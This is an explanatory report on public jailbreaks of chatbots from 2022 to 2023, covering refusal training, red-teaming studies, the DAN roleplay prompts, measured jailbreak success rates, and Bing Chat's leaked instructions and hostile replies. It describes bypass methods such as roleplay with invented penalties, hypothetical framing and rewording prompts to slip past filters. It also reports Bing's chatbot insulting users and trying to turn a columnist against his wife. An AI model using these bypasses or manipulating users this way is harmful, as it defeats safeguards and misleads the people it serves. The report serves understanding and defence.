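# Public jailbreaks and the design of language model safeguards

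## What a jailbreak is and what stood in its way before ChatGPT

A jailbreak is a way of prompting an AI model that gets it to produce output its safeguards are meant to prevent. The models discussed here are large language models, which learn from very large amounts of text to predict what comes next. They run chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude. Developers train these models to decline some requests, such as those for help with malware or weapons. Since ChatGPT's release in November 2022, members of the public have kept finding prompts that defeat this training. Over the same period, developers have added other protections: separate programs that screen requests and replies, monitoring of accounts, limits on who gets access, and bug bounties, which pay outsiders for reporting flaws under stated rules. Layered safeguards are several protections used together so that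 an attacker must defeat all of them.

Developers were attacking their own models and filtering text before ChatGPT existed. Public jailbreaks may have led to some of the safeguards that came later, but they can't be credited with anything developers already had or knew in the autumn of 2022.

### What counts as a jailbreak

People often confuse jailbreaking with prompt injection, as Willison (2024), the programmer who named prompt injection, has complained. He defines jailbreaking as an attack on the safety filters built into the model itself, and prompt injection as an attack on an application that combines its developer's trusted instructions with text from an untrusted source. For example, if an application uses a model to summarise a person's email, a stranger could attack it by sending that person a message that tells the model to forward the whole inbox. The user is the victim of this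 prompt injection, whereas in a jailbreak the user is normally the attacker.

Prompt injection works because a model receives instructions and data as one stream of text and predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) from all of it. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre therefore thinks it quite possible that nobody will ever fully eliminate the problem, according to ITPro's *NCSC issues urgent warning over growing AI prompt injection risks*. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, the agency advises treating the model as "inherently confusable" and limiting what it can do by other means, especially when it operates other software.

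A model can also misbehave with no attacker present, but this is a fault in the model rather than a jailbreak, because nobody has bypassed a safeguard. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) trained InstructGPT, a version of OpenAI's GPT-3, to follow instructions. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, they acknowledged that it still made up facts and produced sexual and violent content without explicit prompting.

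Jailbreaks themselves differ a great deal in reach. Suppose a library runs a chatbot that talks about novels, and the developer has trained it never to give away an ending. One reader hits on a phrasing that gets it to name the murderer in one particular detective story. With every other book the phrasing fails. This is a narrow jailbreak, which unblocks one specific behaviour and little else. Another reader finds a phrasing that works with whatever title she puts into it, and she has a universal jailbreak, one technique that works across a wide range of prohibited requests. (A third reader asks when the book club ends and the chatbot declines to tell him. He has met a false refusal, a harmless request that a safeguard blocks.)

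Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, issued in June 2026 about one of its Claude models, uses "universal" to describe a method that unblocks a wide range of cyber capabilities. A method can be universal in this sense without working on questions about other subjects, such as biology.

A jailbreak's severity depends on both its reach and what it gives an attacker beyond tools already available. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls the second factor capability gain. In its draft scale for rating jailbreaks, Anthropic illustrates the idea with Log4Shell, a software flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to the flaw at that time would rate as severe, assuming no other tool could find it. The same jailbreak would score zero today because every security scanner now detects Log4Shell.

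### How refusal training works

After its first stage of training, a language model produces likely continuations of text. If given a question, it may answer or it may add more questions, since web pages do both. To turn the model into an assistant, developers fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller, more selective set of examples. Ouyang and colleagues describe the procedure in some detail.

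OpenAI first hired about 40 contractors to write the kind of replies it wanted, and researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate them. This supervised stage used about 13,000 prompts. Next, the contractors ranked different replies to the same prompt by preference, and the researchers used these rankings, which covered some 33,000 prompts, to train a second model. This reward model scored replies, giving higher scores to those the contractors would probably have liked more. In the last stage, GPT-3 generated replies to another 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored them, and an algorithm adjusted GPT-3 to make high-scoring replies more likely. The method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, because the scores stand in for human judgements.

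Refusal training uses the same general steps. The written example for a harmful request is a polite refusal, and raters rank the refusal above the reply that complies. Ouyang and colleagues had not yet done this in March 2022. InstructGPT in most cases followed the user's instruction even where harm could result, and when told to be maximally biased it produced more toxic text than GPT-3 models of the same size. They planned to train it to refuse later. By then Anthropic was using human judgements of harm as the training signal, in the work described below.

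A little notation helps to show what such training can deliver. Write p(y | x) for the probability that the model gives reply y to prompt x, and r(x, y) for the reward model's score. Reinforcement learning changes p so as to raise the expected score

E[r(x, y)], with x drawn from the training prompts and y from p(y | x).

After training, the model still produces a set of probabilities, and no line of code checks whether a request is forbidden. If training has raised the chance of a refusal to 99.9% for some harmful request, someone who sends that request a thousand times, with each reply drawn independently, still has about a 63% chance of getting at least one reply that complies (1 − 0.999^1000).

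The average also covers only the training prompts. For a request unlike any of them, the developer relies on the model to generalise from the examples it saw, which it may or may not do. In a harmless case of this problem, Ouyang and colleagues found that InstructGPT sometimes accepted the false premise of a question, and they suspected this was because few training prompts contained one. The human judgements used in training are also noisy, and Ouyang and colleagues' contractors agreed with one another only about 73% of the time. So refusal training produces a tendency to refuse, often a strong one, rather than a hard rule. Attackers have found several ways to work against that tendency, some of which exploit the model's equally well-trained tendency to be helpful.

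### What developers had by autumn 2022

Before ChatGPT, OpenAI already had a filter separate from the model. In August 2022 it released the Moderation endpoint, a service that checks text for unwanted content, and offered it free to developers who built products on OpenAI's models (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022, *New and improved content moderation tooling*). SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI improves its AI-powered content filter and makes it free to use* (2022) described it as a major update to an existing tool, so the company was already filtering content before that summer.

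The service used a classifier, a small model that sorts text into categories. A classifier applied to the user's request is an input classifier, and one applied to the reply is an output classifier. Either can block what it flags. Markov, Zhang and colleagues (2022) considered both uses in *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World*. They started from a GPT model and trained it to score text on eight categories: sexual content, hate, violence, self-harm, harassment, sexual content involving minors, threatening hate and extremely graphic violence. The last three were scored separately from the broader categories.

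Most of their effort went into finding examples, because the worst material is rare. Only 0.04% of the user prompts they sampled involved self-harm. They had the current classifier pick out suspicious or borderline texts from real traffic for people to label, which turned up unwanted content at 10 to 22 times the rate of random sampling. They tested the finished classifier on their own set of public text, using a measure that combines catching bad text with sparing innocent text and has a maximum of 1. It scored 0.97 for sexual content but only about 0.6 for harassment and for graphic violence.

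Markov and colleagues acknowledged that the classifier handled typos and deliberately disguised text poorly, and that only about 5% of its training samples were in languages other than English. A more important gap for jailbreaks is that none of its eight categories covers instructions for making a weapon or a drug, or for breaking into a computer. A calm, well-spelled request for such instructions would have given the classifier little to flag. The service also didn't block anything by itself. Even in the 2026 version, according to OpenAI's documentation, the model generates its reply as usual, and the developer of the product has to check the scores before showing the reply to anyone.

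Account controls also predated ChatGPT. Ouyang and colleagues noted that a company that keeps a model on its own servers can restrict what customers use it for, monitor for misuse, cut off offenders and limit the volume of requests. For most of their project, OpenAI had admitted users from a waiting list. Several of the layers of safeguards that developers later expanded had therefore been described, and were partly in use, eight months before ChatGPT.

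### What the early attacks on models found

The fullest public record of people attacking language models in this period came from Anthropic. In *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) paid 324 American crowdworkers to talk with an AI assistant and try to make it behave badly. At each turn the worker saw two replies and picked the more harmful one. These choices gave Anthropic the comparisons it needed to train a reward model for harmlessness. At the end the worker rated the attempt's success from 0 to 4, and by these ratings about 35% of attacks succeeded.

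The workers made 38,961 attacks in all. Without knowing which they had drawn, they faced models of three sizes and four kinds:

| Kind of model | What protected it | Attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | One example conversation to make it act as an assistant | 5,152 |
| Prompted | Fourteen examples of helpful, honest and harmless behaviour | 21,957 |
| Rejection sampling | A second model ranked 16 candidate replies and passed on the two least harmful | 3,981 |
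| RLHF | Training to maximise the reward model's score | 7,871 |

So only a fifth of the attacks tested the kind of training ChatGPT would depend on. RLHF lowered the average harm, and it helped more as models grew. The largest RLHF model was clearly harder to attack than the smallest, a trend none of the other kinds of model showed. Even with RLHF, many harmful replies remained.

Rejection sampling resisted attacks best, according to the workers' own ratings. In 2022, this was an early published sign that having a separate model choose among replies could protect at least as well as training alone.

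Ganguli and colleagues noted that these models tended to stay harmless by evading questions, an early form of the problem of false refusals.

Reviewers tagged a sample of 1,000 attacks by topic. The most common tags were discrimination and injustice, hate speech and offensive language, violence and incitement, non-violent unethical behaviour such as lying and cheating, and bullying and harassment. Less common tags included self-harm, terrorism and animal abuse. A map of the whole dataset also showed a cluster of 916 attempts to extract personal information. These categories describe kinds of harm, so we can learn little about technique from them. The data was also lopsided, since about 50 workers produced some 80% of the attacks and nobody tried to get harmful computer code, although the models' training data included code. When workers asked about bombs or drugs, Anthropic could not be sure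 that they were able to judge the answers.

In informal attacks that were not part of the dataset, Anthropic's own staff found that the RLHF model would produce harmful text when asked to play a malevolent character. They called this technique a roleplay attack and reported it in print months before ChatGPT's release.

DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, had meanwhile tried to automate red teaming. Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, had one model write questions, a second answer them, and a classifier judge whether the answers were offensive. The target was a chatbot built on Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters, and steered only by a hand-written prompt. Half a million generated questions drew 18,444 offensive replies, or 3.7%. The researchers then used reinforcement learning to reward the question-writer for each offensive reply,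 and in the most aggressive setting the rate rose above 40%. But the questions had become repetitive by then, and 78% of them contained the word "invisible", as in asking what the chatbot would do if it were invisible.

That trade-off between success and variety limits automated attacks, and Perez and colleagues noted that the search can also find only what the classifier recognises as harmful. They recommended the method as a complement to human testers. Because the target had no refusal training, the experiment mainly measured how often a chatbot gives harmful replies under questioning, and much less how well a trained refusal withstands someone trying to break it.

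### Who finds the flaws

All this work is called red-teaming, a practice that began in American military simulations of the 1960s, according to *Operationalizing a Threat Model for Red-Teaming Large Language Models (LLMs)* (2024). *STAR* (2024) uses a definition from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, which describes red-teaming as a structured process for probing AI systems for harmful capabilities, outputs or threats to infrastructure. The term does not specify who does the probing, which matters a good deal when judging the effect of public jailbreaks.

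In internal red-teaming, the developer tests a system with its own staff and tools. Examples include DeepMind's automated attacks, the roleplay attacks by Anthropic's staff, and the checks OpenAI ran on each new version of its moderation classifier. In invited outside testing, the developer gives access to experts, contractors or government institutes. Anthropic's crowdworkers and the specialists who attacked OpenAI's image generator DALL·E 2 were outside testers of this kind. In public discovery, people using a released product find a jailbreak without having been asked to test it. Bug bounties fall somewhere between invited testing and public discovery, since they are open to almost anyone, but on the developer's terms.

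Users had exposed a chatbot's weaknesses in public well before ChatGPT. In 2016 Microsoft took down its chatbot Tay after users provoked it into sending racist and sexual messages to more than 50,000 followers on Twitter. Microsoft later explained that it had prepared for many kinds of abuse but had made a "critical oversight" about this one. Perez and colleagues opened their paper with that admission and gave avoiding such oversights as a reason to automate the search for such failures.

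Tay is a fairly clear case because Microsoft admitted that it had missed the attack. Usually there is less evidence of what the developer knew. Ganguli and colleagues observed that most organisations which red-team their systems have strong incentives to keep the findings to themselves, so a developer may already know about a jailbreak when it first appears on social media. Roleplay attacks are a documented example, since Anthropic had described them in print before ChatGPT was released.

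## ChatGPT and the first public jailbreaks, from November 2022

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 as a free "research preview". It was a fine-tuned model from the GPT-3.5 family, and OpenAI had been offering much the same models to software developers for almost a year. The main change was that anyone with a web browser could now talk to the model. By March 2023 it had tens of millions of users, some of whom wanted to get around its safeguards.

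### What OpenAI admitted at launch

ChatGPT launched with two safeguards, and OpenAI (2022) acknowledged in its announcement that both could fail. The company had trained the model by the same method as InstructGPT, with conversations added, and this time the model had learned to refuse. OpenAI still warned that it would "sometimes respond to harmful instructions". The company also used its moderation classifier to warn about or block some kinds of unsafe content, but expected it to miss some unsafe text and flag some harmless text.

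OpenAI listed another weakness in the same post. Rewording a question, or just sending it again, could change the answer. In OpenAI's example, the model responded that it couldn't answer a factual question, then answered it after someone rephrased it. The same methods can sometimes undo a refusal, which helps people who write jailbreaks.

OpenAI asked users to report bad outputs and ran a feedback contest with prizes of up to $500 in credit. It was particularly interested in harmful outputs that might occur in "non-adversarial conditions", meaning ordinary use, but also wanted reports of novel risks. Much of the feedback came from people deliberately attacking the model.

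OpenAI had tried to break ChatGPT itself before the launch. In *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built*, published in *MIT Technology Review*, Heaven (2023) interviewed four of the people responsible for the model. Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's alignment team, said that everybody at the company had tried to break it, that outside groups had done the same, and that trusted users had had early access. Sandhini Agarwal, who worked on policy, said the team found unwanted outputs, but only of kinds that GPT-3.5 already produced. Because GPT-3.5 was already in use, the team didn't regard ChatGPT as a completely new risk. John Schulman, a co-founder, said the biggest concern was the model's tendency to make things up.

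### From the first day to DAN 5.0

People broke ChatGPT's safeguards in less than a day, according to *Testing Ways to Bypass ChatGPT's Safety Features* (2022), a post on the forum LessWrong. Its author collected the methods then circulating and retested them almost a week after the launch. One method, which relied on a supposed special mode of the chatbot, had worked on 4 December but no longer did. A longer prompt built on the same idea still worked.

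In *A new AI game*, Willison (2022) noted on 4 December that people were calling getting round ChatGPT's safeguards "jailbreaking". He recommended it to readers as a game and a good way to learn about the model. He acknowledged that OpenAI had put real work into prevention, since there would otherwise have been no game, but his intuition was that nobody could fix the workarounds. He argued that a model that predicts the next word from all the words before it can't be taught never to produce a certain kind of list, and that anyone with some imagination could get round the training fairly easily.

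The most famous of these early jailbreaks came from a 22-year-old college student who gave his name only as Walker. According to The Washington Post's *Meet ChatGPT's evil twin, DAN* (2023), he posted it in December 2022 on a Reddit forum where users were sharing ways to make ChatGPT adopt different voices. His prompt asked the chatbot to play a character called DAN, short for "Do Anything Now", to whom the rules supposedly didn't apply. In this role ChatGPT offered opinions on Hitler, blamed the CIA for the Kennedy assassination and gave a date when AI would escape human control. Walker said he had wanted to see whether he could get around the restrictions and to show that they weren't that strict.

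Vice's *The Amateurs Jailbreaking GPT Say They're Preventing a Closed-Source AI Dystopia* calls DAN the earliest known jailbreak of a GPT model. That seems wrong, because people had already jailbroken ChatGPT in the first days after its release. The idea wasn't new either, since Anthropic's staff had described this kind of roleplay attack in print that summer. DAN differed from other jailbreaks mainly in having a name and a following, so many people worked on the same prompt and compared results.

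Within days, some users found that ChatGPT had begun refusing certain questions even when it was playing DAN. Walker and others suspected that OpenAI was blocking the prompt. OpenAI declined to comment on DAN to The Washington Post, although its chief technology officer, Mira Murati, had told the newspaper in December that the company was updating the model every week.

Users then reworded the prompt until it worked again and posted the new versions as DAN 2.0, DAN 3.0 and so on. After a while they noticed that asking the model to pretend was no longer enough. DAN 5.0, which appeared in February 2023 and went viral, added an invented penalty for stepping out of character. The prompt worked even though users could not impose any penalty. Luis Ceze, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, attributed this to next-word prediction. The model had presumably learned from text in which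 a character under threat usually gives in.

It is hard to be sure that OpenAI caused any one of these failures, because replies are partly random and the same prompt can fail for one user and succeed for the next with no change to the model. But OpenAI's staff later confirmed the general practice. Agarwal told Heaven that in the weeks after launch the team reviewed the worst examples people had found and discussed how to fix each one. The team added the jailbreaks it found to the data for training and testing later models.

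### What the staff said they already knew

Agarwal said that users had to resort to convoluted methods to jailbreak ChatGPT, and that OpenAI had not "completely missed" the problem. Leike said that OpenAI had known before the release that jailbreaking was possible.

They were speaking three months after the event and had an obvious interest in not looking surprised. They are still credible on the general point, because the launch post had conceded that the model would sometimes comply with harmful requests. There is less reason to think that OpenAI foresaw how many methods people would find or how quickly they would spread them. The company published no list of known attacks beforehand that anyone could use to check.

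Agarwal also said that ChatGPT's popularity had made many issues the team knew about "bubble up and become critical", so the team now wanted to solve them as soon as possible. On her account, the public had changed OpenAI's priorities more than its knowledge. Schulman did admit to being surprised by how much people probed the chatbot's politics. He thought better choices in collecting the training data might have reduced that problem.

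By March 2023 OpenAI was using adversarial training to try to find jailbreaks before users did. As Heaven describes it, one chatbot wrote text meant to make another break its usual constraints. OpenAI then added the successful attacks to ChatGPT's training data, hoping the model would learn to ignore them. This resembles DeepMind's earlier experiment, except that the attacks now had to get past refusals. Leike was very optimistic that such training could make jailbreaking a lot more difficult, but he didn't know whether the problem would ever go away entirely. He also stressed monitoring how people used the system, because he thought it was very hard to anticipate everything that would happen after a release.

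### How discovery became collective

People who found jailbreaks in December 2022 typically posted a screenshot or the prompt itself on Twitter or Reddit. By spring 2023, there were communities dedicated to sharing jailbreaks. One Reddit forum for jailbreaking ChatGPT gained 12,800 members in six months. Groups also formed on Discord, a chat service where outsiders need an invitation link to join a community.

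Early in 2023 Alex Albert, a computer science student at the University of Washington, set up the website JailbreakChat. Metz (2023), in *Sidestepping ChatGPT's guardrails 'like a video game' for jailbreak enthusiasts*, reports that Albert posted prompts he had seen on forums and some of his own. Visitors could add theirs, try other people's and vote each one up or down according to how well it worked. The votes gave users a rough, continually updated guide to which jailbreaks still worked, and anyone at OpenAI could read it too. Albert's jailbreak newsletter had several thousand subscribers. Participants included anonymous Reddit users, tech workers and university professors.

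An OpenAI spokesperson told Metz that the company encouraged people to push the limits of its models and learned from what they did. But the company would also warn or suspend users who kept sending prompts that broke its rules, and might ban them. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, retweeted one of Albert's posts and wrote that "democratized red teaming" was one reason the company released its models.

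Publicising jailbreaks was an unreliable way to report faults. In Fortune's *White House is working with hackers to jailbreak ChatGPT's safeguards* (2023), Rumman Chowdhury, who was helping to organise a large public red-teaming event for that summer, called it "a scattershot approach". People found a fault and it went viral. Whether the company then fixed it depended on how egregious it was or how influential the person who publicised it was. Some people did write to OpenAI privately, according to Leike.

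### A year of public jailbreaks, counted

Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) provide the best measurement of this activity in *Do Anything Now*. They gathered 15,140 prompts shared between December 2022 and December 2023 on Reddit, Discord and prompt-sharing websites, and in two public datasets. Users of those platforms had marked 1,405 of them, about 9%, as jailbreaks. To check the marking, three people independently labelled a sample of 400 prompts and agreed with one another almost perfectly.

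The jailbreaks came from 803 accounts, 632 of which shared only one. Another 28 accounts kept sharing them for more than 100 days and contributed an average of nine prompts each. The most productive account, on Discord, refined and shared 36 jailbreaks over 250 days and moved on to newer models as they came out.

Shen and colleagues then grouped the jailbreaks by similarity of wording and found 131 "communities", or families of related prompts. Nine in ten of these families had fewer than nine prompts, and they lasted 42 days on average, with two accounts sharing each. The eleven larger families lasted 208 days on average, with 24 accounts sharing each. This fits the story of DAN, in which people copied and altered a prompt that worked, while most others soon disappeared.

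New families of prompts usually appeared on Reddit or Discord and reached the websites about 23 days later. One family took 142 days to move from Discord to Reddit, apparently because its users had asked one another not to share the prompts publicly, where OpenAI might notice them. As a result, some public discoveries were of no use to OpenAI for months.

The count has gaps, particularly at the start. It includes fewer than ten jailbreaks from December 2022, and its first DAN-type prompt dates from 8 January 2023, some time after Walker's post. JailbreakChat contributed 79 prompts and stopped updating in May 2023.

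To test how well the prompts worked, Shen and colleagues took five from each of the eleven large families, 55 in all. They had GPT-4, OpenAI's next model, write 30 questions for each of 13 kinds of use that OpenAI prohibited. They then put every question to each model five times with every prompt, for a total of 107,250 attempts per model. An attempt succeeded if the reply answered the question rather than refusing or evading it. Another language model, ChatGLM, judged the replies. On 400 replies that the researchers had labelled by hand, its judgments matched theirs about 90% of the time.

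These are some of the results for the version of GPT-3.5 that OpenAI had fixed on 1 March 2023:

| Kind of question | Answered when asked directly | Answered with a jailbreak, on average | Answered with the most effective jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud | 0.7% | 63.2% | 100% |
| Illegal activity | 5.3% | 51.7% | 100% |
| Malware | 8.7% | 64.0% | 100% |
| Physical harm | 11.3% | 60.3% | 100% |
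| Legal opinion | 78.0% | 77.9% | 100% |
| Financial advice | 80.0% | 74.6% | 100% |
| Political lobbying | 96.7% | 89.6% | 100% |
| All 13 kinds | 41.0% | 68.5% | 99.8% |

The overall rise from 41% to 68.5% somewhat understates how well jailbreaks worked against refusal training. The starting figure is high only because OpenAI's rules prohibited some uses, such as tailored financial advice, that the model had hardly learned to refuse. In those areas jailbreaks made no difference on average, and sometimes left the attacker worse off. In the first four rows, where refusal training had worked, the average rises from under 7% to about 60%.

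Many of these prompts were universal jailbreaks, and they also worked on models for which nobody had written them. The best prompts succeeded 91% of the time on Google's PaLM 2 and 95% on Vicuna, an openly available model. On both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, five of the prompts succeeded more than 95% of the time, and the oldest of the five had been online for over 240 days. (This is the time for which the prompt was in circulation. It doesn't follow that it worked on the live ChatGPT throughout.)

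A success in this test means only that the model gave an answer. Shen and colleagues didn't check whether the answers were correct or would have helped anyone more than a web search, so the figures are weak evidence of capability gain.

### Why fixing one prompt at a time failed

Shen and colleagues also ran the 55 prompts on two later versions of GPT-3.5, and the comparison gives a fair idea of what a year of fixes had achieved:

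| Version of GPT-3.5 | Average success | Most effective prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March 2023 | 68.5% | 99.8% |
| 13 June 2023 | 67.1% | 99.7% |
| 6 November 2023 | 10.3% | 47.7% |

Between March and June almost nothing changed, even though these prompts were circulating widely. This seems inconsistent with the users' reports that prompts stopped working within days. One possible explanation is that the researchers tested the versions OpenAI supplied to developers, while the company may have been changing other things on ChatGPT's website.

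By November most of the old prompts had stopped working. When the researchers attached the failed prompts to harmless questions, such as what one plus one makes, the model refused those as well, so it was evidently reacting to the jailbreak text rather than the request. The researchers suspected that OpenAI had added a safeguard without announcing it.

This kind of safeguard depends on recognising a prompt's text, which is easy to change. When the researchers randomly altered 1% of the words in the most effective prompts, the top success rate rose from 47.7% to 51.7%. It reached 77.8% with 5% of the words altered and 85.7% with 10%. An attacker typically needed fewer than ten tries to beat the original rate. The fix still had some effect, since across all the prompts such changes brought average success back only to between 27% and 39%, compared with 68.5% in March, but an attacker needs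 only one prompt that works, and forum users were good at finding it.

Blocking a jailbreak took much more work than writing one. OpenAI had to find the jailbreak, decide that it mattered, add it to the training data or a filter, check that nothing else had broken, and release the update. A user only had to reword a prompt, and one that worked could then spread to thousands of people. Each patch also worked best against prompts similar to the new training examples, and users soon found its limits by trial and error.

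If OpenAI had tried to block every version of DAN by making ChatGPT refuse anything that looked like a roleplay attack, it would also have refused many harmless users who wanted a dungeon master or a job interviewer. When Shen and colleagues mapped their prompts by meaning, most of the jailbreaks lay close to ordinary requests for games and stories in which the chatbot plays a character.

Filtering the reply avoids this difficulty in principle, since a reply is harmful or harmless whatever wording led to it. OpenAI's moderation classifier filtered replies, but Shen and colleagues found that it cut the average success rate by only about 9 percentage points. It cut the most effective prompt's success rate by 43 points, but more than half of those attempts still succeeded. Two filters from other developers barely made a difference. The researchers blamed the classifiers' training data, which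 is consistent with the gaps in OpenAI's original categories.

### Whether it mattered

Much of what the early jailbreaks produced was more silly or offensive than dangerous. Mark Riedl, a professor at Georgia Tech, used one to get a forecast for a college basketball tournament, according to Metz, and the forecast was wrong. Albert used his to get better imitations of Hemingway. Another prompt on his site produced an explanation of how to pick a lock, a subject hobbyists have long covered in books and videos.

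Albert thought the safety concerns about the models of spring 2023 were "overplayed". He told VentureBeat, in *Hacker demonstrates security flaws in GPT-4 just one day after launch*, that bad words and terrible instructions for hacking a computer were not the problem. He was more worried that companies were deciding these models' values behind closed doors, and he hoped that jailbreaks would start a public discussion about this. OpenAI's staff had reasoned similarly about the immediate danger, deciding that ChatGPT could do little harm that GPT-3.5 couldn't already do.

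Contributors to Lawfare, an American publication on law and security, got ChatGPT to produce bigoted material about women and Jews on several occasions, and considered it a red flag for OpenAI that this was so easy. The existence of similar material elsewhere is less of an excuse here, because the complaint is partly about what a company's product will produce for the public.

The more serious reply to Albert was that the harm, though small so far, could grow. Brockman expected the stakes to "go up a *lot* over time", and Agarwal told Heaven that they were already higher than six months earlier and might be higher again in a year. Metz observed that people were starting to let chatbots book restaurants and travel. The Washington Post recalled researchers' finding that a program built to discover medicines could also be used to find lethal substances. If models became able to give real help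 with something like that, the same simple tricks might be enough to obtain it.

Whether this should have worried people in early 2023 depended largely on whether developers would fix the weakness before the models became that capable. Willison thought they couldn't, and wanted the public to know that if he was right. Leike thought they could at least make jailbreaking much harder. Tests on the November version of GPT-3.5 partly supported both views. Most of the year's well-known prompts had stopped working, but the best of them regained most of their effectiveness when someone changed one word in ten.

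## Bing Chat, February 2023

While ChatGPT users were still rewriting DAN, Microsoft added a newer OpenAI model to its search engine. On 7 February 2023, it opened the new Bing, with a chatbot, to a limited group of testers and started a waiting list for everyone else. In its launch post, Microsoft (2023) said it wanted real-world feedback to improve its models.

Within ten days, people had got the chatbot to reveal its confidential instructions, and several testers had received replies that insulted or tried to manipulate them. OnMSFT's *Microsoft caps Bing Chats at 50 per day and 5 per session* (2023) mentioned both problems in the same sentence, as things that researchers and journalists had made the chatbot do. But getting the instructions took a deliberate attack, whereas some of the hostile replies came in ordinary conversations.

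### The hidden instructions

Microsoft's *The new Bing* (2023) describes what the model received each time a user wrote to it: the user's message, the recent conversation, the top search results and a "metaprompt". The metaprompt was a set of instructions from Microsoft. It might, for example, tell the model to reply in the user's language. Users couldn't see the metaprompt, but the model could repeat it if asked in the right way.

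The chatbot's instructions and its code name, Sydney, had already leaked online by 14 February, when the New York Times columnist Kevin Roose had the long conversation described below. Roose (2023) recounts in *A Conversation With Bing's Chatbot Left Me Deeply Unsettled* that he asked for both and the chatbot declined. When he asked whether the name was Sydney, it asked how he knew. It also told him that hackers had tricked it into revealing its instructions. This claim is poor evidence of how the extraction worked, because the chatbot could draw on web pages about the leak, and later in the conversation it made up three employees, with surnames and hobbies.

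The extraction was a narrow jailbreak that gave people almost no new capability. They obtained the search assistant's operating rules, which was embarrassing for Microsoft but of little use to a criminal.

### Conversations that turned hostile

On 13 February a Twitter user, Jon Uleis, shared an exchange in which someone asked the chatbot where the new *Avatar* film was showing nearby. It argued that the year was still 2022, suggested that the person's phone might have a virus and told them they had "not been a good user", according to the tweet reproduced in MobileSyrup's *Microsoft has reportedly been testing its Bing AI chatbot “for years”* (2023). In another exchange, which Fortune (2023) took from The Washington Post, the chatbot wrote that it felt "betrayed and angry" after a user questioning it turned out to be a journalist. It also compared Matt O'Brien, a technology reporter at the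 Associated Press, to Hitler, Pol Pot and Stalin, according to GBH's *Microsoft's new AI chatbot has been saying some crazy and unhinged things* (2023).

The *Avatar* exchange was a fault in the model rather than a jailbreak. The user made no harmful request, so refusal training would not have helped.

Roose's conversation is harder to classify. It lasted two hours, and he acknowledged pushing the chatbot in ways he thought might test its limits. He brought up Carl Jung's idea of a "shadow self", the part of the mind that people hide, and asked what the chatbot's would be like. It wrote that it was tired of its rules and wanted to be alive. He then asked what destructive acts this shadow self might enjoy, and the chatbot began a list that a filter removed. He used a mild jailbreak when he asked again as a pure hypothetical, and this time the list stayed on the screen.

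After about an hour, however, the chatbot wrote, unprompted, that it was in love with him and that he didn't love his wife. He tried to change the subject, at one point by asking for help buying a garden rake. The chatbot gave sensible advice and then returned to the subject of love.

Roose didn't think the chatbot had feelings. He suggested that it might have been drawing on science fiction in which an AI seduces a human, or that his own questions had made strange replies more likely. The second explanation fits how the system worked, because the model's input included the recent conversation. An hour of talk about secret desires was therefore part of the text it was continuing. If that explanation is right, Roose contributed to the declarations of love without meaning to.

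### The filter that was already there

The filter that removed the list was an output classifier, and it acted at least three times during Roose's conversation. The chatbot would start writing about something like making a deadly virus or stealing nuclear codes, and then a stock apology would replace the text. The filter was already working two days before Roose's column came out, so it can't have been a response to the column. Microsoft wrote that it had classifiers on both users' messages and generated replies.

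The filter had two weaknesses. It acted after part of the reply was on the screen, so Roose could read and report what it removed. It also let through the hour of declarations of love. Microsoft's examples of problematic content included violence, self-harm, hateful speech and text related to illegal activities, none of which covers a reply telling a man that his marriage is unhappy. Blocking it would have required someone to anticipate that kind of reply, or a classifier that judged the course of a whole conversation.

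### Microsoft's response

Microsoft published its review of the first week, *The new Bing & Edge*, on Wednesday 15 February, according to MSPoweruser's *ChatGPT-powered Bing now has conversation length limit*. Roose's column appeared the next day. Microsoft wrote that it had testers in more than 169 countries and that 71% of them had given the chatbot's answers a thumbs-up. It also acknowledged that in sessions of 15 or more questions the chatbot could become repetitive, or users could provoke it into replies that were unhelpful or in the wrong tone.

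Microsoft attributed the chatbot's behavior to two problems: in a very long session the model could lose track of which question it was answering, and it sometimes picked up the tone of the person writing to it. The company thought the second problem took a lot of prompting and that most people would never see it. This explanation fits Roose's conversation better than the conversation about *Avatar*. Microsoft added that people were using the chatbot for social entertainment, which the company "didn't fully envision".

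On Friday 17 February, Microsoft announced a limit of 5 turns per session and 50 per day in another post, *The new Bing & Edge*. A turn was one question and one reply. After the fifth turn the user had to start a new topic, and the system cleared the earlier conversation from the model's input. Microsoft said that most people found their answer within five turns and only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages.

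Four days later, on 21 February, Microsoft raised the limits to 6 turns per session and 60 per day. Its announcement, *The new Bing and Edge*, also promised that longer chats would return. Microsoft raised the daily limit to 100 on 24 February and stopped counting ordinary searches towards it, according to Neowin's *Bing Chat now supports 100 daily turns in Microsoft's latest update* (2023). Neowin's *Bing Chat now has eight turns for each session* (2023) reported that users had 8 turns per session by 4 March.

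On 8 March Yusuf Mehdi, a Microsoft vice president, tweeted that the limits would be 10 turns per session and 120 per day, and credited the engineers' steady progress on quality (Digital Trends, *Microsoft tests the daily turn limit of Bing Chat once again*, 2023). The limits had reached 15 and 150 by 14 March, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Bing Sidebar In Stable Edge Browser & Bing Chat Limits Increase* (2023), and 20 and 200 by 25 March, according to Pureinfotech's *Microsoft ups Bing AI chats per session and day limits* (2023).

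Within six weeks, users could again hold conversations longer than the 15 questions at which Microsoft had first noticed trouble. The company presumably believed that its other changes had reduced the problem. One was a blunt restriction on topics. *‘You are irrelevant and doomed’* (Mollman, 2023) notes that by 24 February the chatbot politely refused to continue when users asked about its feelings or about Sydney. Microsoft was also preparing a setting that would let users choose between more precise and more creative replies. It is hard to say how much each change achieved, because Microsoft had described the original problem only as "a handful of cases" and gave no rates from before and after the caps.

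### What a cap can and can't do

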